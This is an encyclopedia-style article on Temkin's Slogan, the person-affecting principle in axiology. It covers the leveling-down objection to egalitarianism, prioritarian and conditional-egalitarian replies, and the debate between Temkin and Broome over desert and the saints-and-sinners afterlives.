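# Temkin's Slogan: the claim that nothing is worse if it is worse for no one

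## What the Slogan says and where it comes from

In moral philosophy, the Slogan is the principle that one state of affairs can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, and better only if it is better for somebody. The American philosopher Larry Temkin named it and thinks it is false. It belongs to axiology, the study of which outcomes are better than others, and expresses a person-affecting view, on which outcomes differ in value only through what happens to the people (or other sentient creatures) in them. Many who reject it believe in at least one impersonal ideal, a value that can make an outcome better or worse beyond its effect on anyone's well-being. Proposed ideals include equality and people getting what they deserve.

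The Slogan can sound too obvious to need a defense. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* (2000), Temkin remarks that people almost always put it as a rhetorical question: how could this be worse, when there is no one for whom it is worse? If that question has no good answer, we must reject a fair amount of moral theory. Philosophers argue over whether the leveling-down objection to egalitarianism depends on the Slogan, whether desert refutes it, and whether some amended version can handle choices that determine who will exist.

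### Wording and history

Temkin resolves an ambiguity in the short form by adding "in any respect" twice. In the full version, a situation "cannot be worse (or better) than another in any respect" if it is worse (or better) for no one "in any respect".

Temkin first discussed the principle in drafts of his 1983 Princeton dissertation. He first published on it in 1993, in chapter 9 of his book *Inequality* and in the essay "Harmful Goods, Harmless Bads". The 2000 essay combines and revises these, along with part of a 1994 article on the work of John Broome, a philosopher and economist who defends a related principle.

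The idea predates its name. Temkin credits the philosopher Jan Narveson with advocating it in two papers, "Utilitarianism and New Generations" (1967) and "Moral Problems of Population" (1973). Narveson thought that even if happiness is good, it doesn't follow that we ought to create more people in order to have more of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes his line that we favor "making people happy" but are "neutral" about "making happy people".

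Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who examined such views at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), gave the principle different names in later work. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, the text of a 1991 lecture, called it the Person-affecting Claim. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, called it the Person-affecting View and worded it more loosely, as the claim that nothing can be bad if it is bad for no one. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, his unfinished last paper, has a Narrow Telic Principle, on which an outcome "cannot be worse if this outcome would be worse for no one". "Telic" means that the principle is about the goodness of outcomes. "Narrow" means that it concerns what is better or worse for particular people, whereas a wide person-affecting principle concerns how much people benefit, whoever they turn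 out to be. The Slogan is also narrow, but it does not quite match the Narrow Telic Principle. The difference is easiest to see in an example about equality.

### Equality, priority and "in any respect"

Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Temkin also calls this non-instrumental egalitarianism, because on this view equality has value beyond any good effects. In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) presents it as a concern with comparative fairness. Prioritarians, by contrast, think that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, regardless of how the recipient compares with other people. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

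Egalitarians and prioritarians can agree, as in Parfit's example of a world whose two halves don't know of each other. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 145. Each unit is an equal benefit, whoever receives it. The average is higher in the unequal world, 150 against 145. Egalitarians can still prefer the equal world if they think the inequality is bad enough to outweigh the higher average. Prioritarians can also prefer it, because they can hold that the 45 units the worse off gain count for more than the 55 units the better off lose. The Slogan has no bearing on this choice, since each outcome is worse for half the people.

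The distinction between being worse in one respect and being worse overall begins to matter when nobody gains. Suppose half the population drops from a well-being level of 200 to 100, while the other half stays at 100. Telic egalitarians have to admit that this is in one way an improvement, because the inequality has gone, and the leveling-down objection attacks that admission. But nearly all telic egalitarians are pluralists, who weigh equality against well-being, so they can add that the drop makes things worse all things considered. If the Slogan were only about overall verdicts, it would not threaten their view here, because the drop they judge worse overall is also worse for half the population.

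This is why Temkin insists on "in any respect". A critic who sees no reason at all to level down thinks that doing so would not make things better in any respect, not just that the gain in equality is too small to justify the loss. Only the strong reading of the Slogan supports that view. Parfit makes the same point by distinguishing two kinds of egalitarian. "Strong" egalitarians think that an inequality can make an outcome worse on balance even when it is worse for no one, so a principle about what is worse overall is enough to refute them. "Moderates" think that in such cases the gains always outweigh the loss of equality, so refuting them requires showing that harmless inequality is not bad in any way.

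A version that applied only to overall judgments would therefore allow equality to matter, so long as it never made a change worse overall when the change was worse for no one. This version would be harder to reconcile with some other ideals, such as the beauty of a planet that nobody will ever see. Two outcomes could be equally good for every person and differ only in that beauty. Even a slight value in unseen beauty would then make one outcome worse overall than the other, though it was worse for no one.

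The second "in any respect", the one attached to people, makes the Slogan more permissive. Adler (2024), in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, distinguishes an "all-things-considered" person-affecting principle, which he takes Parfit's Narrow Telic Principle to be, from an "in-a-respect" principle, on which one outcome is not better than another in any respect unless it is better overall for at least one person. The Slogan requires only that the outcome be better for someone in some respect. Suppose that a leveling reform leaves everyone worse off overall but gives one resident a quieter street. The reform is better for that resident in one respect, so the Slogan no longer rules out calling it better in some respect, even in respect of equality, while Adler's in-a-respect principle still does. A counterexample to the Slogan must therefore be a case where an outcome is better or worse in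 some respect but not better or worse, respectively, for anyone in any respect. Temkin accepts this, and in one case about using up natural resources he stipulates that the wasteful policy is in no respect worse for the parents who choose it, while conceding that a real policy probably would be. Any such counterexample also counts against Adler's stricter principle.

### Outcomes and acts

The Slogan is about which outcomes are better, not which acts are wrong. The principle that an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one is a separate one, which Parfit calls the Narrow Deontic Principle. People can hold either principle without the other. According to Parfit, the philosopher David Boonin rejects the principle about outcomes but keeps the one about acts. Conversely, someone could accept the Slogan and still think it wrong to break a promise to the dead, even if the world is no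 worse for it.

The two can be connected, however. Temkin points out that most people who believe in strict duties would also grant that wrongdoing is bad, so an outcome in which someone acts wrongly is worse, other things equal, than one in which they act rightly. Suppose a lie is worse for no one in any respect. The Slogan implies that the lie does not make the outcome worse in any respect. If wrong acts always make outcomes worse in some respect, then the lie was not wrong. To avoid this conclusion, a believer in strict duties can deny that wrong acts affect the value of outcomes, find somebody for whom the lie is worse (perhaps the liar), or reject the Slogan.

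### What follows from it

Written out for two outcomes A and B, the Slogan comes to this:

- If A is worse than B in some respect, then there is someone for whom A is worse than B in some respect.

The same holds with "better" in place of "worse". This conditional is the contrapositive of Temkin's wording, in which "worse for no one" implies "not worse". Temkin labels the short form of this conditional "Slogan*" and calls it a corollary of the Slogan, but the two are logically equivalent.

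The Slogan implies that an outcome must be worse for someone in order to be worse, but it doesn't imply that being worse for someone is sufficient. Someone can therefore accept the Slogan and still think that a small loss to a billionaire makes the world no worse in any respect.

For the same reason, the Slogan does not entail the Pareto principle. Adler states the strong form of that principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto: if some people are better off in one outcome than in another, and everyone is at least as well off, the first is better. Suppose that one person rises from 100 to 110 and nobody loses in any respect. The Slogan implies that the new outcome is in no way worse, but not that it is better. The view that all outcomes are equally good is consistent with the Slogan, because it ranks no outcome as worse than another, but it violates the Pareto principle whenever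 someone benefits and nobody loses.

To derive the strong Pareto principle from the Slogan, we need a further premise, that a benefit to someone makes an outcome better in at least one respect. Then an outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one is better in at least one respect and worse in none, and so better overall. Hardly anyone denies the premise, which may be why people conflate the two principles. Adler's own theory includes a similar premise, that gains in well-being count in favor of an outcome and losses count against it, and the strong Pareto principle follows directly.

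Broome's principle of personal good, from *Weighing Goods* (1991), is similar enough to the Slogan that Temkin thinks the same examples threaten both. It says that two alternatives are equally good if they are equally good for each person, and that one alternative is better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and definitely better for someone. Both parts compare alternatives overall. Parfit's Moderates can accept them, because they agree that half at 100 and half at 200 is better on balance than everyone at 100. But they must still reject the Slogan, because they think the unequal outcome is worse in one respect. Temkin concludes that the principle of personal good is in this way weaker than the Slogan and easier to defend.

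Broome's principle is stronger in another way, since its second part states when an outcome *is* better. Someone who thinks all outcomes are equally good accepts the Slogan but rejects Broome's principle, so neither entails the other. If the same people exist in both outcomes and we can always compare how well off they are, Broome's principle does entail the overall principle that an outcome worse for no one is not worse. Broome has defended his principle against Temkin's cases about desert by arguing that injustice is bad for those who suffer it.

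### Arguments that draw on it

Temkin thinks people rely on the Slogan far more often than they state it, and collects examples from economics and political philosophy. One is efficiency. A situation is Pareto optimal when nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off, and many economists think it irrational, even wrong, to pass up a change that helps some people and hurts none. Passing up the change might be perfectly sensible if the less efficient situation could be better without being better for anyone. The Slogan rules out that possibility, but it cannot be the economists' whole argument, because a change that makes things in no way worse does not necessarily make them better.

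John Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group. Here the Slogan turns up on both sides. When the principle allows enormous gains to the rich for the sake of tiny gains to the poor, its defenders can ask for whom this is worse. Its critics can ask the same question about gains to the rich that leave the poor exactly where they were, which the principle seems to forbid. (One version of Rawls's principle does allow some gains of this kind. Temkin's interest is in how the criticism works, whether or not it is fair to Rawls.)

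Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) has the most famous case. Many basketball fans each freely pay twenty-five cents to see Wilt Chamberlain play, and he becomes rich. Nozick asks whether anyone else can complain on grounds of justice, when third parties "still have their legitimate shares". Nozick's stated point is that liberty upsets any fixed pattern of distribution, but Temkin suspects that much of the example's force comes from the thought that nobody is worse off. To test this, Temkin supposes that Chamberlain's wealth helps drive up the price of housing, food and medical care until third parties, including children and the elderly, are much worse off. Nozick would presumably still defend the exchanges, but many readers would be less sure.

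I doubt the test shows quite as much as Temkin wants.

It shows that harm to third parties counts against the exchanges, which nearly everyone already believes. A reader could believe that and still think that a great inequality with no victims is bad in one way.

John Locke's theory of property raises a similar question. Locke held that people come to own an unowned thing by mixing their labor with it, at least where "enough and as good" is left for others. For Nozick, the crucial question is whether the appropriation worsens anyone else's situation, which seems to suggest that it cannot be bad if it does not. Some philosophers doubt the intrinsic value of rights for similar reasons. T. M. Scanlon wrote that rights need some justification, and asked what could justify them other than the human interests they protect. Others have gone further, arguing that there is no reason to respect an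 apparent right when doing so serves nobody's interests, and that violating one is not intrinsically bad when it benefits some people and harms no one. Since property and rights largely concern what people may do, these arguments also need a premise linking the value of outcomes to the rightness of acts.

Temkin uses the Slogan to explain why readers find these arguments convincing. He does not accuse the writers of invoking it on purpose. He says he is not claiming that Nozick meant to appeal to it in the Chamberlain case, or that it really supports the example. Part of his evidence is his own experience in a Princeton graduate seminar, where Parfit asked how adding extra people with good lives, without making anyone else worse off, could make an outcome worse. Temkin and most of the other students found the question crushing, and he now thinks the Slogan was the reason. Parfit says he was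 not appealing to it, and Temkin grants that some textual evidence supports this.

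## Does the leveling-down objection depend on the Slogan?

Parfit named the leveling-down objection, and found earlier versions of it in Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and Temkin's *Inequality*. With the Slogan as a premise, the objection is a short argument. In the earlier case, half the people are at 100 and half at 200, through no fault or choice of their own, and the better off fall to 100.

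1. If telic egalitarianism is true, the fall makes the outcome better in one respect, because it removes an inequality that was bad in itself.
2. The fall is not better for anyone in any respect.
3. One outcome cannot be better than another in any respect if it is better for no one in any respect (the Slogan).
4. So the fall does not make the outcome better in any respect.
5. So telic egalitarianism is false.

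The argument is valid, so telic egalitarians must reject one of the first three steps. Temkin rejects the third. Philosophers disagree about whether a critic who also rejects the third step can still assert the fourth.

In Temkin's version of the usual illustration, half the people in a world are blind, and somebody could make everyone equal by blinding the sighted. Many people deny that this would improve the world in any respect, and find the suggestion abominable. They object that blinding the sighted would help no one, not to redistributing eyes as such. Parfit imagines that every mother has twins, one of them blind, and that surgeons always move one eye from the sighted twin to the other. He is inclined to think this policy justified, since it would be so much better for the children who would otherwise be blind.

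Blinding people is also a terrible wrong, and that may distort our reaction. As Temkin notes, an egalitarian could say that we must not do evil that good may come of it, so there is no reason to blind anyone even if the result would be in one way better. Parfit avoids this problem with the example of a natural disaster that wipes out the extra resources of the better off. Nobody has done anything wrong, but telic egalitarians must still regard the disaster as in one way welcome.

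The second step relies on a rarely stated premise, that inequality is not in itself bad for those who have less. If it were, the fall of the better off would benefit the others in one respect, and an egalitarian could accept the Slogan and still call the fall an improvement in that respect. Parfit states this premise in a footnote, where he says it is not bad for me if other people are better off than I am, as long as I don't know about them and they don't affect me. He thinks hedonism and the plausible versions of other theories of well-being imply this. Broome disagrees because he thinks unfairness is bad for the people who suffer it.

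Strong and Moderate egalitarians both accept the first step, but they can disagree about which outcomes are better overall. Parfit compares three:

| Outcome | Average |
|---|---|
| Everyone at 100 | 100 |
| Half at 100, half at 200 | 150 |
| Half at 70, half at 200 | 135 |

A Strong egalitarian might rank the second outcome below the first, even though the second is worse for no one. Moderates always rank the second above the first, but their egalitarianism is not trivial, because they can still rank the third below the first despite the third's higher average. Parfit explains that Moderates can treat the two comparisons differently because when inequality grows without making anyone worse off, some people must have gained, so a large loss of equality has to come with large benefits. In the third outcome, part of the inequality comes from losses to the worse off.

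### If the Slogan is false

Temkin says he doesn't understand the position of people who accept his criticisms of the Slogan but still find the leveling-down objection crushing. If an outcome can be better in one respect without being better for anyone, the objection only shows that telic egalitarianism has an implication we may or may not find unpalatable. Egalitarians say that equality is valuable even when it is good for no one. Their critics deny it, but an "insistent denial hardly constitutes an argument". Without the third step of the numbered version, the fourth just contradicts what the egalitarian believes. Xu (2024), in *水準低下批判に対する反論* (a reply to the leveling-down objection), also thinks the objection rests on the Slogan, and defends egalitarianism by criticizing both.

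Temkin thinks people find it compelling to deny that leveling down is better in any respect because they are transfixed by how terrible the world would be if we pursued only equality. But pursuing probably any ideal alone would have terrible results. Kant's insistence on justice whatever the consequences would forbid jailing an innocent man for five minutes to save a million innocent lives. Utilitarianism would require us to torture an innocent person if that made enough other lives very slightly better. Few people conclude that justice and utility are worthless. So Temkin accepts that the world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than the world where half are, but says he would not blind anybody, because equality is not all that matters.

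The comparison with justice helps him less than it seems to. Someone who jails the innocent man to save the million can still feel that the man has a grievance, and we expect some such regret when one value outweighs another. But critics of equality say that once everyone is blind, they don't see even a small consolation in the fact that nobody is better off than anyone else. That reaction is about whether leveling down is good in any respect, so horror at a world devoted to equality doesn't fully explain it.

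Parfit thinks that the leveling-down objection is more plausible than the Person-affecting View, his looser version of the Slogan, and that the View cannot strengthen it. He doesn't argue for this opinion, but one reason to agree is that the Slogan covers every value and every pair of outcomes, whereas the fourth step is about a single change. I might be certain that there is nothing good about blinding the sighted but unsure about desert, or about the beauty of a planet nobody will ever see. I would then gain little by deriving the claim about blinding from the Slogan, since I am less sure of the Slogan. It would add support only if we had some separate reason to believe it. Parfit mentions two possible sources of such a reason: theories that explain what it is for an outcome to be worse by appeal to what is worse for particular people, and some kinds of contractualism, which base morality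 on principles that people could agree to or could not reasonably reject.

It is also common to reject a theory because of what it implies in a particular case. Temkin's own main argument against the Slogan is the judgment that it would be bad for sinners to fare better than saints. A defender of the Slogan could call that an insistent denial too. If the judgment about saints and sinners is evidence against the Slogan, then the judgment about blindness is evidence against telic egalitarianism, and the objection need not depend on the Slogan. But it is then only as strong as people's reactions to the cases, and has little force against someone like Temkin, who doesn't share them. Parfit concludes that the objection has great force but is not decisive.

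### Doran's narrower principle

A critic who gives up the Slogan may still want a principle that excludes equality but allows other impersonal ideals. Doran (2001) proposes one in *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism*. Doran rejects the Slogan but keeps one claim from the person-affecting view, that an outcome is better or worse if it affects people for better or worse. Other things can also matter, depending on Doran's "Principle of Person-Relevance", which ties value to people's willful behavior.

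Many ideals pass this test. Proportional justice, the ideal that how well people fare should be in proportion to how well they have acted, passes because people come to deserve things through what they willfully do. Doran thinks that virtue, autonomy and keeping promises pass too, the last because a person creates the obligation by choosing to promise. Equality doesn't pass, because egalitarians are distinguished by their belief that a gap between people can be unfair regardless of what they have done. So when the better off fall from 200 to 100, nobody benefits and nobody's conduct makes the resulting equality valuable, and the fourth step of the argument follows without the Slogan.

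Dennis McKerlie defends equality as a response to the moral claims of the worse off, which might seem to escape this. Doran replies that McKerlie simply assigns people a claim to equal shares. A promise can explain why someone has a claim, but nothing comparable explains a claim to equal shares. If asserting that people have a claim were enough, we could defend any supposed value in the same way.

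Egalitarians may reasonably ask why only conduct should be able to create impersonal value. They object to inequalities that result from bad luck because nobody chose or deserved them, and Doran's principle rules out that reason from the start. The principle does permit the ideal of proportional justice, on which people should fare in proportion to how well they have acted. Suppose that the blind and the sighted are adults who have acted equally well. They should then fare equally well, so blinding the sighted would be an improvement in respect of proportional justice. If we are sure that it would be no improvement in any respect, the leveling-down objection counts against this ideal too. The problem doesn't arise for Parfit's newborn twins, who haven't yet done anything to deserve anything.

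Doran's principle is one of several alternatives to the Slogan. Some people think the objection rests on a wide person-affecting principle, or on a "welfarist restriction" that ties the value of outcomes to people's welfare, which the philosopher Roger Crisp discusses. Temkin challenges both in *Egalitarianism Defended*.

### Whether prioritarians escape

Many people who favor the worse off become prioritarians because of the leveling-down objection. Temkin reports an argument by the philosopher Ingmar Persson that they gain less from this than they think. Persson argues that people who are attracted to the Slogan should also be attracted to what Temkin calls Improvement, the principle that how much a change improves a situation depends only on the total benefit to the people in it, with harms counting as negative benefits. Suppose that one person is at 20 and another at 80, and we can give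 ten units of well-being to either. The benefit is the same size in both cases, so Improvement implies that the two changes are equally good. Prioritarians think it is better to help the person at 20, so they must reject Improvement. They therefore agree with egalitarians that the value of an outcome does not depend only on how much people benefit.

Temkin says he is not completely sure what to make of this. Prioritarians don't violate the Slogan here, because the first person is better off with 30 and 80 than with 20 and 90. Nor do they violate it in other cases involving a fixed group of people. On the usual version of their view, the value of an outcome is a sum with one term for each person, and each term rises with that person's well-being. If one outcome has a higher total than another, at least one term is higher, so someone is better off. When the people at 200 fall to 100, their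 terms shrink and no one else's grows, so the total falls.

Improvement is also a much stronger principle than the Slogan. The Slogan restricts when one outcome can be better than another, but not how much better it can be. Improvement ranks outcomes with the same people by their total well-being, as utilitarianism does. If everyone attracted to the Slogan had to accept Improvement, they would have to be utilitarians about how to distribute benefits. Many are not, including those defenders of Rawls's difference principle who appeal to the Slogan. *Teleological Egalitarianism vs. the Slogan* (Ramsay 2005) defends the Slogan as the basis of the leveling-down objection and argues that it can accommodate prioritarianism. A prioritarian can say that priority increases the moral value of a benefit, so it adds no value when nobody benefits.

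Persson's argument still rules out one way of defending the Slogan. Prioritarians can't say that the goodness of an outcome is only its goodness for the people in it. Ten units are worth as much to the person at 80 as to the person at 20, so the extra value prioritarians see in helping the person at 20 is not extra value for that person.

Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, describes a different argument that Persson gave later. Suppose that each unit of well-being up to 100 has a moral value of 1, and each unit above that has a moral value of one half. With one person at 100 and another at 200, the total moral value is 250, an average of about 0.83 for each of the 300 units of well-being. If the second person falls to 100, the total drops to 200 but the average rises to 1. Leveling down has therefore improved the average moral value of benefits. Weber replies that prioritarians don't care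 about that average. Leveling down might also raise people's average height, and that wouldn't be a problem for prioritarians either. According to Porter (2011), in *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection*, Persson's argument depends on the claim that anyone indifferent to the average must also be indifferent to the overall value. That claim is hard to believe, because the two can move in opposite directions, as they do here.

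Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, raises a more serious problem by asking what it means for an outcome to be better "in one respect". Weber gives a simplified version of the answer: A is better than B in some respect if the difference between them in that respect would make A better overall, were there no other relevant differences. Two people at 100 have the same total well-being as one at 50 and one at 150, but with the weights I used above, the equal outcome has a moral value of 200 and the unequal one only 175. So if equality is the only relevant difference, prioritarians think the more equal outcome is better. If Brown's analysis is right, they must therefore call leveling down better in respect of equality, and prioritarianism violates even the literal wording of the Slogan. Brown concludes that critics of egalitarianism need either a better analysis or a different objection.

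Weber answers that prioritarians don't value equality for its own sake, so the leveled-down outcome is not better in prioritarian terms. But equality differs from average height: with no other relevant difference, making people more equal would make an outcome better on the prioritarian view, while making them taller would not. To resist Brown, prioritarians should add that an outcome is better in a given respect only if that respect helps to explain why it is better. Two people at 100 are a better outcome than one at 50 and one at 150 because fifty units do more good when they go to the person at 50, not because the gap between the two people is smaller.

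Prioritarians have to state their view with some care. They say that benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, and someone might take this to mean that we should weight a person's whole gain or loss by the level at which the person starts. Weber shows that this reading can go wrong when people change places in two stages. For example, suppose that Ann starts at 200, and Ben and Cara start at 100. Suppose also that the weight is 1 for someone who starts at 200, 3 for someone at 100 and 6 for someone at 50.

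| Stage | Ann | Ben | Cara | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 to 100: −100 | 100 to 50: −150 | 100 to 200: +300 | +50 |
| Second | stays at 100: 0 | 50 to 100: +300 | 200 to 100: −100 | +200 |

Each stage counts as an improvement, yet Ben and Cara end where they began and Ann has lost 100 units. The usual version of prioritarianism avoids this by giving each unit a weight that depends on where it falls on the scale. Cara gains and then loses the same units, so they cancel out. Ben's cancel out too, which leaves only Ann's loss.

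### Equality only when someone benefits

Egalitarians could instead give up the first step of the numbered argument. Conditional egalitarians think that equality is valuable in itself, but only when it benefits someone. Temkin credits the term to Andrew Williams, who used it more broadly for the view that equality has value only in some circumstances. Shelly Kagan and Frances Kamm have both defended the underlying idea that a feature can matter in one setting and not in another. Perhaps universal blindness cancels the value of equality, leaving nothing to weigh against the harm. Conditional egalitarianism is consistent with the Slogan, because it holds that equality never improves an outcome unless someone gains.

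The condition will seem ad hoc without a reason for it, and one possible reason is that equality matters as part of treating people fairly when their interests conflict. Segev (2009), in *Second-order equality and levelling down*, develops a conception of equality along these lines and argues that it escapes the objection. If blinding the sighted would do nothing for the blind, their interests don't conflict over doing it. Christiano and Braynen (2008), in *Inequality, injustice and levelling down*, also deny that the principle of equality implies that leveling down is in any way better. They defend a "common good" conception of equality, which favors states where everyone is better off over those where everyone is worse off. A critic might reply that such a principle already gives some weight to well-being, and ask what equality contributes by itself.

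Nils Holtug argued in "A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism" (2007) that conditional egalitarianism is not a plausible way out of the leveling-down objection. A simpler two-stage case, which Weber also describes, shows one of the difficulties. Half the people are at 100 and half at 200. First, the worse off rise to 101 while the better off fall to 99. Then everyone moves to 100. Each stage reduces inequality and benefits someone, so a conditional egalitarian can call each an improvement in respect of equality. Together, the stages only lower the better off from 200 to 100, which is no improvement in respect of equality on the same view. A conditional egalitarian who accepts all three verdicts has to deny that "better in respect of equality" is transitive, because the last outcome is better in this respect than the middle one, and the middle one better than the first, but the last is not better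 than the first.

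## Desert, justice and what is good for people

Temkin doesn't want to seem to be attacking the Slogan just to save egalitarianism, so his main counterexample is about desert. He compares two afterlives with the same saints and the same sinners in each. The numbers here are only for illustration:

| Afterlife | Saints | Sinners |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20 |
| Second | 80 | 90 |

Temkin compares two afterlives. In the first, everyone fares as they deserve to, given how they lived on earth. In the second, the saints are as well off as in the first, but the sinners are better off than the saints. The second is worse for no one in any respect, so the Slogan implies that it is not worse in any respect. Temkin thinks most people would find this hard to accept. They believe it is in some way bad for mass murderers to fare better than saints, and proportional justice, an ideal he finds in Aristotle,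 Kant and W. D. Ross, explains why. In a footnote, he asks what reason God could have for preferring the first afterlife if the Slogan were true.

He also says that according to the Slogan the second afterlife is better. That conclusion needs the same further premise as the Pareto principle, that benefits always count in an outcome's favor. A defender of the Slogan could say instead that undeserved happiness is worth nothing, so the two afterlives are equally good. But believers in proportional justice think the sinners' extra happiness makes things worse in one way, which the Slogan rules out.

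Temkin lists four responses. We could reject proportional justice. We could accept it and reject the Slogan, as he does. We could keep both by making desert an exception to the Slogan. Or we could insist that injustice is always bad for somebody, however well off people are in other respects.

People who doubt that anyone deserves to suffer may be tempted to reject proportional justice. Temkin has some sympathy with this, and more with the idea that nothing done in one lifetime could merit endless punishment. But his example needs only the milder belief that people shouldn't benefit from crime, and in particular that evil people shouldn't lead blissful lives or end up better off than saints. Someone who thinks that nobody is responsible enough to deserve anything will reject even this belief.

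The last two responses save the Slogan but make it much less useful in argument. If desert is an exception, a critic can't use the Slogan against another ideal without showing that that ideal isn't also an exception. And if injustice is always bad for someone, an egalitarian can say the same of inequality.

### Is injustice bad for the saints?

Broome gives the last of these responses in *Weighing Goods*. He agrees that the second afterlife may be worse, but thinks that if it is, that is because it is bad for the saints. Since the saints ought to do better than the sinners, it is unjust for them to do worse, and in his view an injustice is bad for its victims, so the saints only appear to be as well off as before.

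Any harm to the saints from the injustice is enough to save the Slogan, because the second afterlife is then worse for someone in one respect. But Broome says that the harm may make the change worse on balance, which would take more harm. Suppose that the two groups are the same size and we simply add up well-being. The sinners gain 70, so the injustice would have to bring the saints from 80 to below 10. It is hard to believe that a saint in heaven could lose so much because of how someone else is doing. Broome could give the saints' losses extra weight, but the injustice would still have to harm them a great deal.

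Temkin doubts that the injustice harms the saints. Perhaps the saints are in one heaven and the sinners in an even better one, and the saints have no idea that the sinners exist. Or perhaps they know and, being saints, are happy for the sinners. Temkin can't see how the saints' lives are any worse in these cases, yet the injustice seems just as great. He thinks Broome has conflated a theory about what makes an outcome good with a theory about what is good for an individual.

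Many people think it is bad for you if your friends betray you behind your back, even if you never find out and nothing else in your life changes. If they are right, an injustice could be bad for the saints even if they don't know about it. It is harder for Broome to explain how it could be bad for them if they would be happy for the sinners, since an injustice that its victims would welcome is not much like a betrayal.

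In his next reply, Temkin grants that injustice is bad for the saints. Suppose that the saints' lives have also improved in other ways, so that they would be at 90 without the injustice, which lowers them to 80. The sinners are at 90. The second afterlife is now at least as good for everyone and better for the sinners, so Broome's principle of personal good implies that it is better. Temkin still thinks it isn't, because the saints really are worse off than the sinners. He expects Broome to answer that this counts the injustice twice, first as a harm to the saints and then as a defect in the outcome. But if the injustice is supposed to consist in sinners faring better than saints, compensating the saints for the harm doesn't remove the injustice as long as they remain worse off than the sinners.

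This reply works only against the principle of personal good. If the injustice harms the saints, the second afterlife is worse for them in one respect, so we can call it worse in respect of justice without contradicting the Slogan. To refute the Slogan, Temkin needs a case where the injustice isn't bad for anyone.

Temkin describes a variation, which he credits to Parfit, in which there are no saints. In one outcome the sinners get what they deserve, say 20. In the other they get 90, which is more than they would have deserved had they been saints. If the second outcome is unjust, and injustice must be bad for someone, it must be bad for the sinners. Hegel might have accepted that, since he thought punishment honors a criminal as a rational being and that the guilty have a right to it. Temkin replies that a clear-thinking criminal could give up this right without reservations.

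Broome agrees that the happier outcome isn't worse for the sinners, but he denies that it is unjust. In his view, retributive justice determines only how people should fare relative to one another. It requires sinners to be worse off than saints, but doesn't set a level of well-being for either group. If there are only sinners and they all do well, there is no injustice. A world of saints who fare badly because of natural conditions may not be very good, but it isn't unjust.

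Temkin thinks that desert has both a relative and an absolute part. To see the relative part, suppose again that saints deserve 80 and sinners 20. In one outcome the saints get 80 and the sinners 90, and in another the saints get 160 and the sinners 40. The first is closer to what people deserve in absolute terms. In it, only the sinners get too much, by 70, while in the second the saints get 80 too much and the sinners 20 too much. Yet most retributivists would say that the second is more just.

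Temkin draws on theories of punishment to argue that desert is partly absolute. Kant thought that the principle of retaliation fixes both the kind and the amount of a just penalty, and Ross thought that an offender should ideally suffer no more than he inflicted. Both mean more than that murderers should do worse than thieves. If desert were purely relative, and decent citizens deserved to do four times as well as vicious thugs, then levels of 400 and 100, 80 and 20, or 8 and 2 would be equally just. Temkin thinks 80 and 20 is the most just of these, though he allows that 400 and 100 might be better all things considered.

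The evidence from punishment is weaker than it looks. Punishing an innocent person, or punishing a guilty one too harshly, is worse for the person punished, so the Slogan is consistent with the idea that it is bad. The Slogan conflicts only with the idea that it is bad when the guilty do too well. Many people who think we may, or even must, punish criminals would not say that a reformed thief's happy retirement on an otherwise empty island makes the world worse. The sinners-only case therefore depends on a more controversial view of desert than the original case does, although in the original case Broome can say that the saints are harmed.

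In the end, Broome and Temkin each rely on what seems more plausible to them. Broome finds the principle of personal good more appealing than the counterexamples to it, while Temkin finds it easier to reject the principle than to give up proportional justice.

### Three theories of well-being

The Slogan links what makes outcomes good to what is good for people, so its defenders need a theory of what that is. Temkin considers the three usual theories and argues that no plausible version of any of them supports both the Slogan and the conclusions people draw from it.

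On the mental-state theory, only conscious states are good or bad in themselves. The classical utilitarians accepted this both as a theory of what is good for a person and as a theory of what makes an outcome good. Temkin thinks it is much more plausible as the first. Someone could believe that the saints are no worse off unless they feel worse, but that the outcome is still worse because it is unjust. These beliefs together are inconsistent with the Slogan. Someone who accepts the theory in both roles can also accept the Slogan and use it to argue against equality, but must then also deny that justice, freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights have value of their own.

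On the desire-fulfillment theory, it is good for people to get what they want. The unrestricted version counts all of a person's desires, and the restricted version counts only desires about the person's own life. Parfit argues against the unrestricted version. He imagines meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal, and he strongly wants the stranger to recover. Much later, when he has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. It seems implausible that the cure makes Parfit's own life go better.

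In a contrasting case from Temkin, Jean has a strong desire that certain graves be well tended and a much weaker desire for some sun-tan oil. Liz can fulfill either desire equally easily and has no duty to provide the oil. Most people would say that if Liz is going to fulfill one desire, it would be better to fulfill the stronger. We should assume that Jean never learns what happens to the graves, since otherwise her pleasure or relief might be good for her. Temkin concludes that the restricted theory may be right about what is good for people and the unrestricted theory about which outcomes are good. If so, tending the graves makes the outcome better without being good for Jean or anyone else, and the Slogan is false.

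Discussing this argument in "Welfare and Outcome" (2002), Robert Shaver points out that Parfit's desire was in the past as well as about someone else. Perhaps the stranger's recovery isn't good for Parfit because he no longer has the desire. We could then exclude past desires from our theory of well-being and keep present desires about other people and things. Jean still wants the graves tended, so on this theory it would be good for her if Liz tended them, and the case would no longer threaten the Slogan. To rule out this reply, Temkin needs an example where the person still has the desire. Suppose that Parfit remembers the stranger and goes on hoping, but never hears about the cure. Many people will again say that the cure isn't good for Parfit, which helps Temkin, but this is less obvious than in the original example.

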